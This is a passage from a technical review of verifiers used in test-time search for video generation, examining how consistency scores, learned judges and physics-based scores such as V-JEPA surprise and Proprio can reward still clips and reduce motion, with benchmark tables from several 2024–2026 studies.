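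Large movements can also distort VBench's ranking of models. *FVMD* (2024), which proposes a motion-based measure, reports that VBench disagreed with human judgement in one case because the real reference videos contained intense movement. Across the five models it compared, VBench scores correlated with human ratings at 0.76 and the proposed measure at 0.85, a small difference for so few models.

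### Adding motion to the same model

Comparing different generators can't show whether motion itself lowers the consistency scores, because a model that produces more motion may also be worse in other ways. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen by the Mean*, provide a more direct test. Their method, THAW, makes an existing model produce more motion without retraining it.

THAW changes how the sampler exaggerates the difference, g, between the network's outputs with and without the prompt. Yin and colleagues split g into two parts. One is its average over all frames, which pushes every frame in the same direction. The other is the remainder, r, which varies from frame to frame. At the first denoising step of the small Wan model, r held only about 1.6% of the squared size of g, so exaggerating g as a whole did little to make the frames differ. THAW adds an extra amount of r early in denoising:

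new velocity = usual velocity + d·(‖g‖/‖r‖)·r

The factor in brackets makes the addition d times the size of g, however small r is. For both Wan models, d was 2 and the addition applied to the first 40% of the steps. The method needs no extra calls to the network.

The table shows VBench results without and with THAW. All the figures are percentages of the maximum.

| Model | Dynamic degree | Subject consistency | Background consistency | Flickering | Smoothness | Total |
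|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 1.3B | 40.3 → 54.2 | 97.81 → 96.61 | 95.98 → 95.79 | 99.52 → 99.45 | 98.87 → 98.79 | 78.60 → 79.59 |
| Wan 14B | 30.6 → 45.8 | 96.77 → 95.64 | 97.32 → 97.02 | 99.61 → 99.49 | 99.11 → 98.97 | 79.84 → 80.71 |
| LTX-Video | 56.9 → 72.2 | 90.07 → 87.34 | 96.41 → 97.42 | 99.77 → 99.66 | 98.87 → 99.49 | 72.07 → 74.77 |

Subject consistency fell on all three models. On the two Wan models, the other three consistency terms also fell, so a verifier made of those four terms would have scored the versions with less motion higher. On LTX-Video, however, background consistency and smoothness rose. Dynamic degree was measured on only 72 clips per model, and the gains amount to 10 or 11 more clips passing the test. The 95% confidence intervals for these gains have lower bounds of 4 to 7 points and upper bounds of 23 to 25.

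The totals rose partly because they include dynamic degree. Under the official weights, the small Wan model's total rose by 0.99 points. Dynamic degree added 0.85, the semantic score added 0.38, and frame quality added 0.02, while the four consistency terms subtracted 0.26.

Yin and colleagues also tested 16 other ways of adjusting guidance, and one of them, β-CFG, is close to a real example of a frozen clip. On the small Wan model, none of its 72 clips passed the motion test. It had the best score of all 18 settings on each of the four consistency terms, so a search that used only those terms would have ranked it first. Yet its total of 73.35 was the second lowest. Compared with the unmodified model, the consistency terms added 0.9 points to its total, while dynamic degree subtracted 2.5. Duller frames and a poorer match to the prompts subtracted another 3.7.

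Low motion makes a high subject consistency score easier to reach but doesn't guarantee one. On the large Wan model and LTX-Video, β-CFG's clips also hardly moved, but their subject consistency was lower than the unmodified model's. A clip can fail the motion test while its colours or shapes change, and in a separate test on LTX-Video, β-CFG altered colour saturation by 118% on average.

Viewers mostly liked the added motion. Ten people compared 40 pairs of clips, each pairing THAW with a tuned version of ordinary guidance. They preferred THAW overall 67% of the time on the small Wan model, 78% on LTX-Video and 71% on HunyuanVideo-1.5, but they clearly favored its motion as more natural only on LTX-Video. THAW also scored lower for smoothness and coherence over time on both Wan models in VMBench, a benchmark designed for motion. The lost consistency was probably due partly to real damage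 and partly to formulas that penalize any movement.

### Camera drift that counts as motion

Dynamic degree can also overrate a clip, because it measures movement anywhere in the picture. If the camera slides sideways past a motionless dog, every pixel moves and the clip passes. Yin and colleagues avoid this in their main measure of motion by estimating the camera's movement from the background and subtracting it. The correction matters on CogVideoX-5B, where THAW increased the camera's movement by 1.86 pixels per frame and the subject's own movement by 1.82.

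*Steady-Forcing* (Minar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) generates long nature scenes as if filmed from a tripod, so any camera movement is a mistake. A river, for example, should keep flowing while its banks stay in place. These clips can fail because the water gradually stiffens into a fixed texture or because the whole scene slowly slides and warps. But stiffened water can raise VBench's background consistency score, and a sliding scene raises its dynamic degree score.

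The table compares their model, Steady-Forcing, with Causal-Forcing, the model that had the highest average. These are results for 60-second clips from 23 prompts.

| Score | Causal-Forcing | Steady-Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Background consistency | 87.73 | 95.60 |
| Smoothness | 97.05 | 99.13 |
| Imaging quality | 68.30 | 71.59 |
| Flickering | 94.04 | 98.44 |
| Aesthetic quality | 55.91 | 64.85 |
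| Dynamic degree | 91.37 | 37.43 |
| Average of all six | 82.40 | 77.84 |

Steady-Forcing scores higher than Causal-Forcing on five of the six metrics, but its average is lower because of its dynamic degree score. Without dynamic degree, the averages would be 85.92 for Steady-Forcing and 80.61 for Causal-Forcing.

This upset comes partly from how Minar and colleagues calculated the average, which gives raw scores equal weight. With the official scaling and the half weight for dynamic degree, Steady-Forcing would lead 80.5 to 77.8. It would also lead on the two- and four-minute clips, while Causal-Forcing would keep a very small lead on the five-second ones. A search that includes dynamic degree at full weight is therefore much more exposed to camera drift than the leaderboard is.

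Drift could explain Causal-Forcing's low background consistency, but Minar and colleagues did not measure the camera's movement separately from the water's, so it is uncertain how much of the movement was drift. They also ran Causal-Forcing with their own settings for a fixed camera, so its scores may not reflect the model as released.

Their blind viewing test left out Causal-Forcing, so it doesn't settle the question. It did compare Steady-Forcing with three other models, all of which had a higher dynamic degree on 60-second clips. In 138 four-way comparisons, the 23 viewers still chose Steady-Forcing as best for continuity of motion 71% of the time, and no other model reached 12%. They chose it about as often for keeping the view steady.

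### What VBench-2.0 changed

VBench-2.0 (2025) has an entirely new list of 18 dimensions, which omits the first version's four consistency terms. It also replaces dynamic degree, a single test for movement of any kind, with several tests that depend on which movement the prompt describes. These cover the order of motions, changes in objects' relative positions, changes in an object's attributes, interactions between people, and the path of the camera. Another dimension, motion rationality, concerns whether the motion makes sense.

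A frozen clip can gain far less from such a list. If the prompt says that a dog runs to the water and then lies down, a clip of a motionless dog gets the order of events wrong, however sharp and consistent it looks. Camera motion has its own dimension, so camera drift no longer earns points just because the pixels move.

Some of the old incentive to favour nearly still videos probably remains. Three dimensions concern a person's anatomy, clothes and identity, which are easier to keep intact when the person hardly moves. A search that used only those three as its verifier could again favour stillness, even though other dimensions in the full benchmark would penalize it.

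## Learned judges and physics-based verifiers

A formula such as subject consistency rewards one property of a clip, whether or not viewers care about it. Many searches instead use a neural network trained on human ratings to predict what people like, or on real footage to model how scenes usually change. The input and training data of such a verifier determine what it can reward, and some receive no information about motion.

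### Image judges averaged over frames

ImageReward scores one picture at a time against the prompt. The CachedSearch verifier, which Saini and colleagues built from it, is an average over eight frames:

V = (1/K)·Σ R(fₖ, c), with k running from 1 to K

where R(fₖ, c) is the score of frame fₖ for the prompt c, and K is 8. V has no term that compares one frame with another, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. That is why shuffling the frames, or playing them backwards, leaves the score unchanged.

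Motion can still affect V indirectly, because fast movement blurs single frames. But a loss of motion may not be visible in single frames, as with the CachedSearch drafts, which had 8% less average optical flow than the full clips at the most aggressive setting.

*VideoScore* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar average based on CLIPScore. Across 760 clips, its rank correlation with human ratings was −0.15 for amount of motion and about zero for prompt match. The correlation for prompt match reached 0.35 on a second set of clips.

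### VideoScore

VideoScore, the judge that He and colleagues built, takes a whole clip and its prompt and returns separate scores for visual quality, temporal consistency, dynamic degree, match to the prompt, and factual consistency (whether the content fits common sense).

The training data came from 11 generators, most of them now old. Twenty raters scored 33,600 clips, each one to three seconds long, as bad, average or good on each aspect. The researchers later raised some of the best clips to a fourth grade, "perfect", and added 4,000 real clips with the top grade on every aspect. They took a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, replaced the layer that outputs words with one that outputs five numbers, and trained it to minimize the squared difference from the human scores.

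On the 760 test clips, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.85 for visual quality, 0.82 for temporal consistency, 0.68 for dynamic degree and 0.60 for match to the prompt. These figures are probably close to a best case, because the test clips came from the same sources as the training clips and 80 of them were real clips that automatically received top marks.

Motion raises a clip's score on dynamic degree, one of the five aspects. In the same test set, a simple measure of pixel change between frames correlated positively with human ratings of dynamic degree (0.38) but negatively with ratings of temporal consistency (−0.25) and visual quality (−0.20). Clips from these generators tended to look worse when they moved more, so an average of the five scores could still favour a clip with little motion.

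He et al. used that average to pick the best of five clips per prompt from each of eight older generators, across 700 prompts, and graded the chosen clips with EvalCrafter, a separate benchmark. The overall grade rose for seven of the eight generators, and by an average of 2.3 points across all eight. The average grade for matching the prompt rose by 5.0 points, though more than half of that gain came from one generator, and the average motion grade rose by only 0.8.

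### VisionReward and VideoReward

*VisionReward* (2024) replaces a single rating with a checklist. A vision-language model answers a series of yes-or-no questions about the clip, and the program turns each answer into aᵢ = 1 or 0. The score is

V = w₁·a₁ + w₂·a₂ + w₃·a₃ + …

with weights learned from human preferences. *Video-T1* describes a list of 29 questions, while Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, describe one of 64. A checklist makes it easy to find out why a clip scored badly. But yes-or-no answers are coarse, and two clips with the same answers get the same score even if the dog runs more naturally in one of them.

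Liu and colleagues (not the group that wrote *Video-T1*) built VideoReward, the verifier in the EvoSearch video experiments. They generated 108,000 clips from 16,000 prompts with 12 generators, and paired clips that different generators had made from the same prompt. Annotators compared 182,000 pairs, choosing a winner or a tie separately for visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. They then trained a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters to score each clip on each of the three criteria.

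Training connects the scores to the annotators' choices with a formula. If clips A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A wins) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + θ·exp(r_B))

The formula for B is the same with the letters swapped, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Liu and colleagues set θ = 5, which gives two clips with equal scores a 67% chance of a tie and each clip a 17% chance of winning. If A scores two points higher than B, it has a 60% chance of winning, and the chance of a tie falls to 38%. Without the tie term, the model often gave clearly different scores to clips that annotators considered equal.

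VideoReward should penalize a clip of a motionless dog. The annotation guidelines asked for clear movement and no still scenes, and the instructions in the model's input call for a low motion score if a clip is largely static. However, the model calculates its visual and motion scores at input positions that come before the prompt, so neither score can take the prompt into account. Liu and colleagues chose this order so that a clip's visual score wouldn't change with the prompt. The drawback is that the motion score can't reflect whether the prompt asked for a running dog or a sleeping one, which only the prompt-match score can do.

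Steering generation without the prompt-match score can make clips match the prompt less well. Liu and colleagues trained a related judge that works on noisy latents and used its gradient to push generation towards higher visual and motion scores alone. VideoReward then rated the steered clips above unsteered ones 86% of the time for visual quality and 93% for motion, but only 27% for match to the prompt.

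### How often the judges agree with people

Liu and colleagues also measured how often each judge ranked a pair of clips the same way people did. The table leaves out pairs that people called a tie, so guessing is right about half the time. The older clips come from GenAI-Bench, and the recent ones come from a benchmark the researchers built.

| Judge | Older generators, overall | Recent generators, overall | Recent generators, motion |
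|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.6% |
| VideoScore | 71.7% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| VisionReward | 72.4% | 67.6% | 61.0% |
| VideoReward | 72.9% | 73.6% | 74.7% |

On older clips, the three judges do about equally well. On recent ones, VideoScore does no better than chance, presumably because it was trained on short, low-resolution clips with faults that newer generators rarely produce. Every result that uses VideoScore as a held-out measure for a recent generator therefore calls for caution, including the beam-search and CachedSearch results.

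The motion column is a less fair comparison than the overall columns because Liu and colleagues used a motion-specific score only for VideoReward. To predict which clip had better motion, they used the average of all five aspects for VideoScore and the total score for VisionReward.

VideoReward's 74.7% accuracy also covers only a minority of the pairs, because it excludes ties. When ties counted as a possible answer, random scores were right on 59% of the motion comparisons. A random scorer can achieve that only by calling every pair a tie, so people must have seen no difference in motion quality in about 59% of pairs. VideoReward was right on 66% of all pairs, seven points better than always answering "tie".

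Agreement may be even lower during a search, where the clips come from a single model. The benchmark has 26,457 pairs from 420 prompts and 12 generators, close to the 27,720 that would result from pairing all the generators with one another on every prompt, so it mostly compares clips from different generators, as VBench's human tests do.

*Aligning Human Sense* (2026) trains reward models on Video-Bench, a set of 8,799 clips from seven generators with ratings on nine dimensions. These include whether the clip shows the requested action and the quality of the motion, and a search can easily improve one at the expense of the other. The paper uses the reward models to fine-tune generators, so its results don't show how well the reward models would work in a search.

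### Asking a general vision-language model

A general vision-language model can serve as a verifier with no further training. The program gives it some frames and a question, then converts the answer into a number. In *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prompted two Qwen models to answer 1 if a video obeyed the laws of physics and 0 if it didn't. They scored each video by the logit of the answer "1", the raw value from which the model calculates that answer's probability, so they could rank two clips even when the answer to both was 1.

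They tested the method on Physics-IQ, a benchmark of filmed physical events. The generator gets a still image or the first three seconds of a real scene and continues it for five seconds. The benchmark compares where and when things move in the generated video with the real footage. When the generators started from still images, best-of-16 with the older judge, Qwen2.5-VL, lowered the Physics-IQ score on all four generators, by 0.7 to 4.8 points. Qwen3-VL raised it by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

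The largest loss was on the generator MAGI-1, where the overlap between generated and real motion in both space and time fell from 0.146 to 0.093. Either too little motion or motion at the wrong moment would produce such a drop.

Larger models from 2024 were also weak judges. In tests by He and colleagues, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.23 on average, and at 0.28 for dynamic degree. These results don't show how well today's strongest models would judge videos, because those models are far more capable than GPT-4o or a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters.

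Any model of this kind, trained or general, can judge only the frames it receives. VideoReward samples two frames per second, so a five-second clip becomes ten frames. If a dog's legs complete exactly two strides per second, they are in the same position in every sampled frame, and the input doesn't show that they moved. If two paws merge for a third of a second, that error can also fall between samples.

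Liu and colleagues found that using more frames generally improved their judge. Its motion scores also clearly improved when they sampled frames at a fixed interval instead of taking a fixed number per clip, especially for clips of different lengths. With a fixed number of frames, a longer clip has larger gaps between frames, so slow movement in a long clip can look the same as fast movement in a short one.

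### Surprise in a latent world model

Yuan and colleagues developed a verifier that needs neither human ratings nor questions. It uses V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta that learned from large amounts of video by filling in hidden parts. The model doesn't predict the missing pixels. It predicts a numerical summary of them, called an embedding, which tends to keep information about objects and their movement and drop fine texture. The program scores a clip as follows:

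1. Take a window of 16 frames and hide the last eight.
2. Have V-JEPA 2 predict the embedding of the hidden frames from the first eight.
3. Compute the embedding of those frames as they appear in the clip.
4. Measure the surprise, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.
5. Move the window forward by eight frames, repeat, and average the results.

The search keeps the clip with the lowest surprise score, which doesn't depend on the prompt. Each window covers only about a second of video, so the score can miss it when a ball rolls behind a box and comes out a different colour three seconds later.

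Best-of-16 search with this verifier raised the four generators' scores by 4.1 to 6.8 points on Physics-IQ, a benchmark the search doesn't optimize. OpenAI's Sora 2, for instance, rose from 42.30 to 46.43. MAGI-1 rose from 55.22 to 60.34 when it continued real video.

Yuan and colleagues also tried steering denoising with the gradient of the surprise. By itself, this changed the Physics-IQ score by at most 0.2 points and took five times as long as ordinary generation. Combined with best-of-16, it raised MAGI-1's score to 62.00, 1.7 points more than best-of-16 alone, but took about five times the total computing time. SMC did worse than best-of-N. On one generator, SMC with 16 particles scored 29.24, compared with 32.90 for best-of-16 and 27.76 for a single clip. The researchers suspect that unreliable early scores made the particles collapse onto poor candidates.

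The lack of a prompt noticeably worsened the results when the generators worked from text alone. The next table shows the share of clips that passed an automatic grader with best-of-8 selection on VideoPhy, a set of 344 prompts about physical interactions.

| Generator | Obeys physics | Matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed 5-billion-parameter model | 28.0 → 34.9 | 56.9 → 50.3 |
| MAGI-1 | 25.0 → 32.8 | 54.4 → 45.3 |
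| Wan2.2 | 18.1 → 20.9 | 63.5 → 55.2 |

The search lowered prompt scores by about as many points as it raised physics scores, and by three times as many on Wan2.2. People noticed less of a loss when Yuan and colleagues had five annotators compare 100 clips per generator, made with both search and steering, with ordinary clips. The two summary columns in their results are consistent only if their labels are swapped. With the labels swapped, the annotators preferred the searched clips for physics in 62% of decided comparisons on the unnamed model and 70% on MAGI-1. For match to the prompt, the figures were 47% and 51%.

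### The generator's own prediction error

Hassan, Messaoud and colleagues (2026), in *Proprio*, use the generator itself as the verifier. Their score is the same error that the generator learned to minimize in training. The program mixes fresh noise x₁ into the finished latent x₀, as in training, and compares the network's predicted velocity v̂ with the correct one. The residual is

‖v̂ − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

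and a lower value is better. This is closely related to the clean-video estimate, xₜ − t·v̂. Substituting the mixing formula shows that the residual equals the squared distance between x₀ and that estimate, divided by t². Proprio therefore measures how well the generator can restore a clip after noise has partly covered it. Like the latent judge in LatSearch, it works without decoding the video, but it needs no training of its own.

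The full method adds three refinements:

- *Middle noise levels.* With little noise, the clip is easy to restore whatever it shows. With a lot, hardly anything of the clip remains to test. Hassan and colleagues use four levels between 0.3 and 0.6 of the sampling schedule.
- *Weights for stability.* At each level the program tries four draws of noise and calculates the mean residual and its variance. A level counts in proportion to 1 divided by its variance, so one that depends heavily on the particular noise has little influence.
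- *A motion mask.* Most of a typical clip is static background. The mask M gives each position a weight between 0 and 1 according to how much it changes over time, and the masked score is Σ M·(residual) / (Σ M + δ), where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The recommended hybrid score is 20% unmasked and 80% masked. Taken literally, the masked formula gives a perfectly frozen clip the best possible score, 0, because the mask M is 0 everywhere. This may not matter in practice, since generated clips always change a little and the program rescales the mask.

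As a first check, Hassan and colleagues paired 45 real videos with generated ones that broke a law of physics. The generator's own residual was lower for the real video in 37 of the 45 pairs. This test is easier than a search because the researchers hand-picked clear failures and every pair had a real video to find.

They then compared verifiers on Physics-IQ with the same 16 candidates for each scene:

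| Clip chosen by | Wan2.2 5B | TurboWan 14B | HunyuanVideo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 29.45 | 31.25 | 31.63 |
| Qwen | 28.51 | 31.32 | 32.23 |
| V-JEPA 2 surprise | 32.40 | 34.67 | 34.75 |
| Proprio, hybrid score | 32.46 | 35.13 | 35.13 |

Proprio gained 3.0 to 3.9 points over a random pick and performed about as well as the surprise score. The larger gain in the paper's abstract, from 32.2 to 37.5 on TurboWan (a fast version of Wan2.2), comes from combining best-of-8 with gradient descent on the starting noise to lower the residual.

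With text prompts, the benefit depends on whether clips must also match the prompt. On the hard half of VideoPhy2, a newer version of VideoPhy, the share of TurboWan clips that passed on physics rose from 47.8% to 58.3%. The share that passed on both physics and the prompt rose only from 23.3% to 23.9%, or one more clip out of 180. HunyuanVideo improved more on the combined measure, from 20.0% to 25.0%.

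A human test used 64 pairs of clips, including some made with the second technique. In the search comparisons, people judged the clip with the lower residual more physically plausible 67% of the time. Those comparisons paired a low-residual clip with a high-residual one, a wider gap than between a selected clip and a random one.

### Why an easily predicted clip can be wrong

Both physics verifiers reward clips that a model can predict, and predictability depends on more than physics. Suppose a predictor guesses p for what comes next, and the real outcome y varies from one occasion to another. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

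average of ‖y − p‖² = (spread of y around its mean) + ‖(mean of y) − p‖²

The first part is uncertainty in the scene itself, which remains even if the predictor models physics perfectly. The second is the predictor's mistake. The surprise score also fits this formula, because it is half the squared distance between vectors of length 1. When a dog gallops through shallow water, nobody can predict where each drop will land, so even real footage would have a large error. A video of a dog standing on dry sand is easy to predict and physically possible, but it doesn't follow the instruction to show the dog running.

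Physically correct events can also be surprising. Yuan and colleagues report that their search failed to produce a balloon that explodes when a lit match touches it, or liquid that overflows from a bottle. The generator may never have made such a clip. But if it had, the burst would have been hard to predict from the frames before it, and an intact balloon might have scored better. The researchers acknowledge that surprise also reflects perceptual factors other than physics.

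Another weakness of having a generator score its own videos is that it may restore its habitual mistakes as easily as correct motion. If it has learned to make balls bounce too high, a clip with that error will have a low residual. Hassan and colleagues accept that their method can't supply dynamics the generator never learned. *Sampling headroom is not selection gain* found in its own tests that neither Proprio nor VideoReward reliably picked the better clips, and it warns that internal consistency need not mean physical correctness.

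The published results don't show how much these verifiers favour stillness. When Yuan and colleagues searched MAGI-1 clips on VideoPhy, all four VBench consistency scores rose, with subject consistency going from 94.43 to 96.27. They interpret this as better quality, but calmer clips would also raise these scores, and they did not report dynamic degree. Hassan and colleagues, whose search raised TurboWan's subject consistency from 0.92 to 0.95, did not report it either.

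Hassan and colleagues did check whether Proprio helps among clips with similar amounts of motion. They divided TurboWan's clips into three groups and compared Proprio's picks with random ones in each:

| Amount of motion | Physics-IQ score, random → Proprio | VideoPhy2 physics pass rate, random → Proprio |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 24.8 → 32.0 | 70.8 → 81.9 |
| Medium | 33.0 → 33.0 | 77.4 → 78.9 |
| High | 33.6 → 41.0 | 59.4 → 58.0 |

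The gains within groups mean Proprio does more than pick still clips. On VideoPhy2, though, almost all of the gain is in the low-motion group, and random clips with a lot of motion passed less often than the others. A search could therefore raise the overall pass rate just by choosing clips with less motion, and the comparison doesn't include how many of Proprio's picks fell into each group.

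## What optimizing a verifier does to motion

VBench's consistency formulas give a frozen clip the highest score, but generators rarely produce one. Whether a search makes videos stiller in practice depends on how the verifier's scores vary with motion among the clips a generator produces.

Oshima and colleagues tested whether optimizing an ordinary quality score removes motion as a side effect. They selected clips by one score at a time and looked at how much the chosen clips moved. Two other experiments involve motion but don't test for this side effect. *Sampling headroom is not selection gain* includes a rule that deliberately picks the stillest clip, and tests whether that clip is physically better. Saini and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical clips, one with slightly less motion than the other, to see which learned judges rate higher.

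### Selecting by one score at a time

Oshima and colleagues used Latte to generate 64 clips for each of 91 prompts. Thirty are captions from MSRVTT, a standard video dataset. The rest come from DEVIL, a benchmark that sorts prompts by how much movement they describe. Its high-motion prompts include one about two dogs chasing each other round a corner, and its static prompts include one about a cat looking at the camera.

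The researchers scored each clip for subject consistency, smoothness, aesthetic quality, imaging quality, match to the prompt and amount of motion. For motion, they replaced VBench's pass-or-fail test with a continuous score:

motion score = log(Σ ‖vₜ‖)/16

where vₜ is the optical flow between frame t and the next frame. This score keeps rising as a clip moves more, so it still separates clips that would all pass the VBench test. The logarithm makes the differences small, though. If it is a natural logarithm, halving all the movement in a clip costs only 0.043, about as much as a fall in subject consistency from 0.97 to 0.93.

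The motion score tended to correlate negatively with many of the other scores. Such a correlation can mislead if it mixes clips from different prompts, because a sandstorm, for example, may involve a lot of movement and also be hard to generate well. A search compares clips made for the same prompt, so picking the best of 64 for each prompt is a closer test of how search affects motion.

In that test, selecting clips for consistency, smoothness or frame quality alone tended to favor those with little movement. Selecting for match to the prompt worked better overall, but could overlook faults within single frames. The evidence consists of example clips, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

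The normal model of best-of-N gives a rough estimate of how much motion is lost. If a score has a correlation of −r with motion among clips for one prompt, picking the top-scoring of N clips lowers motion by r·e(N) standard deviations on average. The table gives the calculated loss for three possible correlations.

| Correlation between score and motion | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
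| −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| −0.3 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| −0.5 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.17 |

At a correlation of −0.3, the chosen clip would move less than the median clip 62% of the time with four candidates and 77% of the time with 64. Video searches often use four or eight candidates, so they should lose less motion than the best-of-64 examples, unless the verifier's scores correlate more strongly with stillness.

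### How much motion the prompt asks for

Losing motion does no harm if the prompt describes a sleeping cat, so Oshima and colleagues had the vision-language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o rate the clips from 1 to 10. They instructed the models to check for too much movement in scenes that should be still and too little in scenes that should be lively.

On the high-motion prompts, the motion score correlated with these ratings more strongly than the consistency scores did. Subject consistency and smoothness mattered more on the medium and static prompts. Aesthetic quality also matched the ratings better in scenes with little movement, where there is less motion blur.

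The researchers then combined the six scores into one verifier. They tried weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for each score and kept the combination that correlated best with the ratings. The best weight for motion was larger on high-motion prompts than on medium or static ones, and GPT-4o's ratings gave motion more weight than Gemini's did. The best weight thus depends on the prompt and on the model that supplies the ratings. Neither model is a close substitute for human raters. On a separate set of human-rated clips, the correlation with human ratings was 0.49 for Gemini's scores and 0.51 for GPT-4o's.

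One experiment includes motion ratings before and after search. Oshima and colleagues ran beam search on the MSRVTT captions with weights fitted to three prompt sets, then graded the results with VideoScore on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Weights fitted to | Motion | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Match to the prompt | Average of all five aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 2.91 | 2.32 | 2.01 | 2.67 | 2.40 |
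| MSRVTT captions | 2.88 | 2.50 | 2.27 | 2.74 | 2.53 |
| Medium-motion prompts | 2.89 | 2.49 | 2.26 | 2.73 | 2.54 |
| High-motion prompts | 2.90 | 2.36 | 2.03 | 2.68 | 2.42 |

The motion rating fell by at most 0.03, which could easily be chance with 30 prompts, so a verifier with fitted weights doesn't seem to remove much motion on ordinary captions. But the weights that changed the motion rating least also lost most of the benefit of searching, raising the average by 0.02, compared with 0.13 or 0.14 for the other two sets.

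These figures are ratings by a learned judge, and a small loss of actual movement might not affect them. Oshima and colleagues also describe their searched clips as more dynamic than the unsearched ones, including clips from CogVideoX and Wan, but they support this with selected examples.

### Picking the clip that moves least

The least-motion rule in *Sampling headroom is not selection gain* keeps the candidate whose successive frames differ least, so it needs no trained judge. If the difference is measured as the average change in pixel values, the rule ranks clips exactly as VBench's flickering score does, and selecting by it optimizes one of the scores that a frozen clip maximizes.

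The researchers tested it on 192 scenes from Physics-IQ, a benchmark of filmed physical events. They used four candidates per scene and fixed every choice before calculating any Physics-IQ scores.

| Clip chosen by | Wan2.2 5B | ABot 14B | Cosmos3-Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection, one clip | 25.07 | 40.52 | 27.72 |
| VideoReward | 25.76 | 39.62 | 29.89 |
| Proprio | 25.30 | 41.07 | 31.31 |
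| Least motion | 30.33 | 43.69 | 35.10 |

Picking the stillest clip added 3.2 to 7.4 points over a single clip and did better than VideoReward and Proprio on all three generators. On Wan2.2, the score from picking the stillest clip rose to 31.90 with 16 candidates, while VideoReward's fell to 25.16.

Under the normal model, the least-motion rule's gain of 5.3 points with four candidates should grow to about 9.0 with 16, but it grew only to 6.8. This may be because avoiding the clips with the most motion brings most of the benefit, and choosing the stillest of 16 adds little more.

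VideoReward was trained to penalize still scenes, which may explain part of its poor result. It may give a livelier clip a higher motion score even when the real event was calm. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

### Is the stillest clip better or just safer?

The result could mean that excess motion is often a physical error. Generators may make objects slide when nothing has pushed them or make a fixed background ripple. In one test scene, where a ball should leave a ramp, a clip in which the ball kept bouncing scored 36.9, while one in which it left the ramp correctly scored 59.1. If many candidates contain unwanted movement, choosing the one with the least will often avoid a real fault.

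The benchmark itself may also reward stillness. One part of its comparison is the overlap between the areas that move in the generated clip and in the real one. In simplified form, this is

overlap = (area that moves in both)/(area that moves in either)

Suppose a real ball crosses 5% of the picture. In one generated clip, the ball follows the correct path, but the background ripples over another 15%, so the overlap is 5/20, or 25%. In a second clip, the ball stops halfway and nothing else moves, so the overlap is 2.5/5, or 50%. The second clip scores twice as high even though only the first gets the ball's path right. This measure can therefore favour too little motion over too much, but it doesn't favour a completely frozen clip, which would score zero.

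The researchers also divided all 198 scenes into a calm half and a lively half by how much the real footage moved. Physics-IQ has two real recordings of each event. The researchers graded the clips against one recording and used the other to build a reference selector, which picks the candidate most similar to that second recording. A real user wouldn't have that recording, but the selector shows how much better an informed choice could be.

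| Generator | Calm scenes: least motion | Calm scenes: reference selector | Lively scenes: one clip | Lively scenes: least motion | Lively scenes: reference selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 5B | 31.54 | 32.09 | 25.97 | 28.93 | 32.24 |
| ABot 14B | 46.93 | 46.82 | 40.80 | 39.86 | 43.72 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 33.23 | 33.78 | 32.48 | 36.87 | 39.96 |

On calm scenes, picking the stillest clip did almost as well as comparing the candidates with a recording of the event. The comparison scored about half a point higher on two generators and no higher on the third.

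On lively scenes, the reference selector scored 3.1 to 3.9 points higher than the least-motion rule, and all three 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. The least-motion rule still scored higher than a single clip for Wan2.2 and Cosmos3-Nano, but it scored 0.9 points lower for ABot. Its gains on the lively half were 3.0, −0.9 and 4.4 points, which, with the averages over all scenes, imply gains of roughly 7, 7 and 10 points on the calm half. The calm-half gains are approximate because the overall averages leave out six scenes.

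The least-motion rule therefore works best where little should move, which is consistent with both explanations. Unwanted movement stands out in a calm scene, and a benchmark that favours stillness would also reward the rule most there. Human ratings of the chosen clips could help separate the explanations, but the researchers didn't collect any.

The lively half also includes moderate movement, since it is the half of the scenes with more motion than the median. A prompt such as "a dog runs across a beach" is harder for the rule because the movement is the main thing the user asked for. Physics-IQ scenes also start from real images or footage, which already fix much of what the clip shows. A text prompt alone constrains the generator less, leaving more room for a still scene that looks plausible but doesn't show the requested action.

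### Penalizing motion on one benchmark and rewarding it on another

The paper that proposes the least-motion rule also describes a combined selector, which adds a motion term to other evidence about each clip. The sign of that term depends on the benchmark. The selector penalizes motion on Physics-IQ and on OpenS2V, which tests videos made to show a given subject. It rewards motion on the robot scenes of PAI-Bench, because a robot arm that never moves can't complete its task.

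On PAI-Bench, the motion reward made little difference to the official score. Adding it to the selector's other terms changed the average by +0.0006 on Wan2.2, −0.0006 on ABot and −0.0004 on Cosmos3-Nano, and all three confidence intervals included zero. The average combines eight scores, which cover aesthetics, imaging quality, smoothness, three kinds of consistency and two measures of faithfulness to the starting image. None of them measures the amount of motion, so the average can't show whether the reward led the selector to choose clips with more motion.

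OpenS2V does have a motion score, so it can be used to measure how a motion penalty affects the motion in the chosen clips. For each of 180 tasks, the selector chose one of four clips, each from a different source. It gave equal weight to low motion and to how well the clip's source had done on the same task with other seeds. The table compares its choices with the average of the four sources, which is the expected result of a random choice.

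| Score | Average of the four sources | Chosen clips |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 0.234 | 0.122 |
| Smoothness | 0.604 | 0.648 |
| Aesthetics | 0.136 | 0.154 |
| Naturalness | 0.215 | 0.280 |
| Average of all seven scores | 0.389 | 0.399 |

The motion score fell by almost half. It was also below 0.172, the lowest score of any single source, so the selector must have picked the stiller clips within sources as well as the stiller sources. Most of the other scores rose, and together they raised the overall average slightly, so a user who looked only at the average would conclude that selection had helped.

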